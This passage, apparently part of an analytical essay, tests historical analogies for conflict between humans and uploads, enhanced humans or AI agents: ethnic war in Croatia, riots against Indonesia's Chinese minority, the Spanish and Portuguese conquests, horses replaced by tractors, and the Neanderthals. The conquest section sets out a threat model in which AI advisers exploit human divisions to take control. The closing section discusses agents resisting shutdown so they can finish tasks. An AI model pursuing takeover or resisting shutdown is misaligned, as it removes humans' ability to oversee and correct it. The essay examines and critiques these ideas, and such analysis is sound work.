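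Small events can turn this kind of worry into war. A summary of de Figueiredo and Weingast's *The Rationality of Fear* lists three causes of ethnic violence: insecure leaders, frightened citizens, and uncertainty about the other side's intentions. Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader, claimed that the Croatian government was dangerous, and some of its actions seemed to confirm this. Suppose a Serb family thinks there is a 10% chance that the government plans to persecute them. Persecution would be five times as bad for them as an early war, so war makes sense only if the chance of persecution is above 20%. The government then dismisses Serb police officers, which it would certainly do if it planned persecution and would have a one-in-three chance of doing if it did not. The family's estimate should rise to 25%, which makes war the better choice even though the government is probably harmless.

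Governments often try to prevent such wars by sharing power. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* finds strong evidence that they do so strategically, depending on how threatening a group is. A fixed share can cause problems later. Morelli and Rohner (2010) argue that conflict is more likely when nobody can credibly change a minority's share of the country's wealth in the short run. Weighted voting that gave uploads a quarter of all votes would have this problem if their economic and military power kept growing.

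Unaugmented humans would be the majority when the first uploads asked for guarantees. Uploads would have good reason to doubt those guarantees if humans were building better tools for controlling software. Humans could later become the minority and have the same doubts. The analogy fits uploads best, because both sides would understand what persecution meant. Uploads would have less reason to fight than the Krajina Serbs, who had farms and houses to lose, because an upload could send itself to a friendlier country in minutes. Humans who became the minority could not escape that way.

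Wealth can endanger a minority without any shift in military power. Amy Chua argues in *World on Fire* (2003) that free markets sometimes make a small ethnic group much richer than everyone else, while democracy gives power to the poor majority. Politicians can then win support by blaming the rich group. Chua's examples include Indonesia, where people of Chinese descent were about 3% of the population and, by her estimate, controlled around 70% of the private economy. In May 1998, rioters in Jakarta and other cities burned Chinese shops and raped Chinese women. More than a thousand people died, many of them looters trapped in burning buildings.

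The 70% figure is disputed, and the timing does not quite fit the theory. The riots came in the last days of President Suharto's dictatorship, before free elections had given the majority any power. The Indonesian case is better evidence that a rich minority is vulnerable when the ruler who protects it falls.

Enhanced humans could easily be in this position. They would be few and rich, and most of their neighbours, police officers and soldiers would be unaugmented. They would be safer if other parents could buy enhancement for their children, because resentful families would then have a way to join them. In Hanson's scenario, unaugmented humans are the small, rich group instead. The theory fits AI agents poorly while they cannot own anything, since the rich minority would be their human owners.

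### Conquest by a small force

In the ethnic cases, the majority had the advantage of numbers. In his AI Impacts post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses three conquests to argue that a tiny group can defeat a much larger one. He is responding to people who think an AI system could take over only if it were stronger than everyone else combined.

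Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. The city fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him for months, although Spain took another forty years to end all resistance. Afonso de Albuquerque set out in 1506 to control trade in the Indian Ocean for Portugal. By 1513 he had taken several of the ocean's most important ports, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers.

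Kokotajlo thinks European weapons helped but were not good enough to explain these victories. In several of Afonso's battles the enemy had more cannon than he did. The conquerors also had experience of similar campaigns and were skilled at allying with their enemies' enemies. In the final attack on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many of them from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had never conquered.

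Critics, including Matthew Barnett, object that disease was the main reason the Spanish conquests in the Americas succeeded. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed many of its defenders and leaders. It had probably reached the Inca empire before Pizarro, killing the emperor and setting off a civil war between his sons. The critics add that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, because Africans had immunity to Old World diseases and Europeans lacked protection from African ones.

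Afonso is Kokotajlo's best answer to the objection that plague and civil war made the conquests possible, since neither played a part in his success. But Afonso wanted ports rather than empires, and he had better ships than his opponents. He also failed to take Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos, but withdrew this after reading three history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

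Kokotajlo also denies that he picked only the successes, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. Yet some expeditions failed completely. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four members of the expedition reached Mexico City eight years later. The conquests show that a small force can sometimes defeat an empire, but they do not show how often this is likely to happen.

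AI agents best fit the analogy with the Spanish conquest of Mexico, because in both cases the newcomers gain power through divisions among the defenders. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which humans with AI advisers defeat another group of humans, and the advisers end up in charge of the winners. Those winners would be in the position of the Tlaxcalans, who helped Cortés destroy a hated rival. Spain then took control of the whole region and broke treaties with its allies, although Tlaxcala kept some privileges for centuries.

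Two differences could reverse the result for AI agents. Humans build these agents, test them and can study their behaviour for years, whereas the Aztecs had never seen Europeans. Humans also still supply the chips and electricity that agents depend on, while the Aztecs could not cut off Cortés's food from a distance. Enhanced humans could also be a small group with a moderate advantage, but they would have grown up among the people they were trying to conquer, and many would have reasons to change sides.

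### Horses

American farms lost nearly 90% of their horses and mules without anyone fighting a war against the animals. Their number fell from 26.7 million in 1918 to fewer than 3 million by 1960, according to Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*. Over the same period, tractors went from supplying about a tenth of farm pulling power to almost all of it. The number of horses in cities, mines and other non-farm settings fell much faster, by about 90% between 1910 and 1925.

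Farms took longer to replace horses because early tractors could plow but could not work between rows of growing crops. In 1940, about four-fifths of the farms with tractors still kept horses or mules as well. By 1954, after better machines had spread, only about a third did. Employers might likewise need both workers and AI for years, until the machines could do the last few tasks.

Land was part of the reason for getting rid of the animals. A grown farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year. Horses and mules used 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 and 5 million in 1960, and farmers turned the rest over to food and fibre for people. Smith worries about this mechanism, in which a resource becomes worth more in another use. It doesn't require hostility. It fits AI agents and their owners, and cheap uploads, better than it fits enhanced humans, because enhanced humans would need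 about as much food and housing as anyone else.

Tractors also replaced people, and by 1960 they were saving the labour of 1.7 million farm workers. Unlike horses, those workers could move to a city, learn another trade, vote for farm subsidies or sell land they owned. They also decided for themselves whether to have children, whereas farmers stopped breeding horses they did not need. Unaugmented humans would have the same protections for as long as other jobs existed and courts and governments still answered to them. The number of horses in the United States partly recovered, reaching 5.3 million in 1999, but nearly all were kept for recreation, and few people would want to depend on others enjoying their company.

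### Neanderthals

Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival in much of Europe. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* notes that claims of direct confrontation between the two remain unproven, although modern humans may have harmed Neanderthals just by occupying the best places to live. The disappearance is therefore an uncertain precedent for Annas and colleagues' fear that a new human species would destroy the old one.

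Experts disagree about why Neanderthals went extinct. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 respondents, most of them researchers in the field, to rate possible causes from 0 to 6. Small population size scored highest, at 4.4. As a group, demographic causes averaged 3.4, environmental causes 3.1 and competition with modern humans 2.4. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* concludes from population models that a small population alone could have led to extinction, through inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and bad luck.

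Newer genetic evidence weakens the inbreeding explanation. In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) studied DNA from 27 late Neanderthals in Belgium and France. Harmful mutations had not built up over time, and these Neanderthals lacked the signs of mating between close relatives found in Siberian Neanderthals. The population could still have died out because it was small, but slow genetic decline now looks less likely to be the reason.

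Neanderthals may also have disappeared partly by interbreeding with the newcomers. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, show that repeated small-scale immigration and interbreeding could have replaced almost all Neanderthal genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years, even if neither group had an advantage. If newcomers replaced 1% of a group's genes in every generation, less than 2% of the original genes would remain after 400 generations, or about 10,000 years.

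Enhanced humans could have children with unaugmented people, so the two groups might merge over many generations without a war. Uploads and AI agents could not mix with humans in this way. One explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance is that there were only a few thousand of them, but this does not apply to any of the three cases because there are more than eight billion humans. Since the cause of the disappearance is so uncertain, the Neanderthals are weak evidence for either violent replacement or a peaceful merger.

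### Whether designed agents would have human motives

Most of these cases involve people who wanted freedom, status, land or revenge. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that such motives evolved because natural selection favoured ancestors who protected themselves and competed for rank. AI systems did not evolve this way, so intelligence alone would not make them want to survive or dominate. If this is right, the history of human conflict is a poor guide to how AI agents would behave.

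The four incidents that Anthropic examined give this view some support, because the models were pursuing assigned tasks, not goals of their own. But models learn from human writing, and experiments have found that some favour their own group, as Tajfel's schoolboys did. An agent with no survival instinct might still resist being switched off, because it cannot finish a task once it has stopped running.

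The objection does not apply to unedited uploads, which would inherit evolved motives, such as the fear of death, from their human originals. Enhanced humans would also have these motives unless the enhancement changed them. The histories of slavery, voting rights and ethnic war therefore apply more directly to both than to AI.

The cases also differ in how much they depend on evolved motives. The Haitian rebels fought on against terrible odds because they hated slavery, and an agent indifferent to its own freedom would not have done so. Fearon's argument about Croatia assumes only that a group has something to lose and can foresee a change in power. Tractors, which have no motives, replaced horses because owners wanted cheaper farm work.
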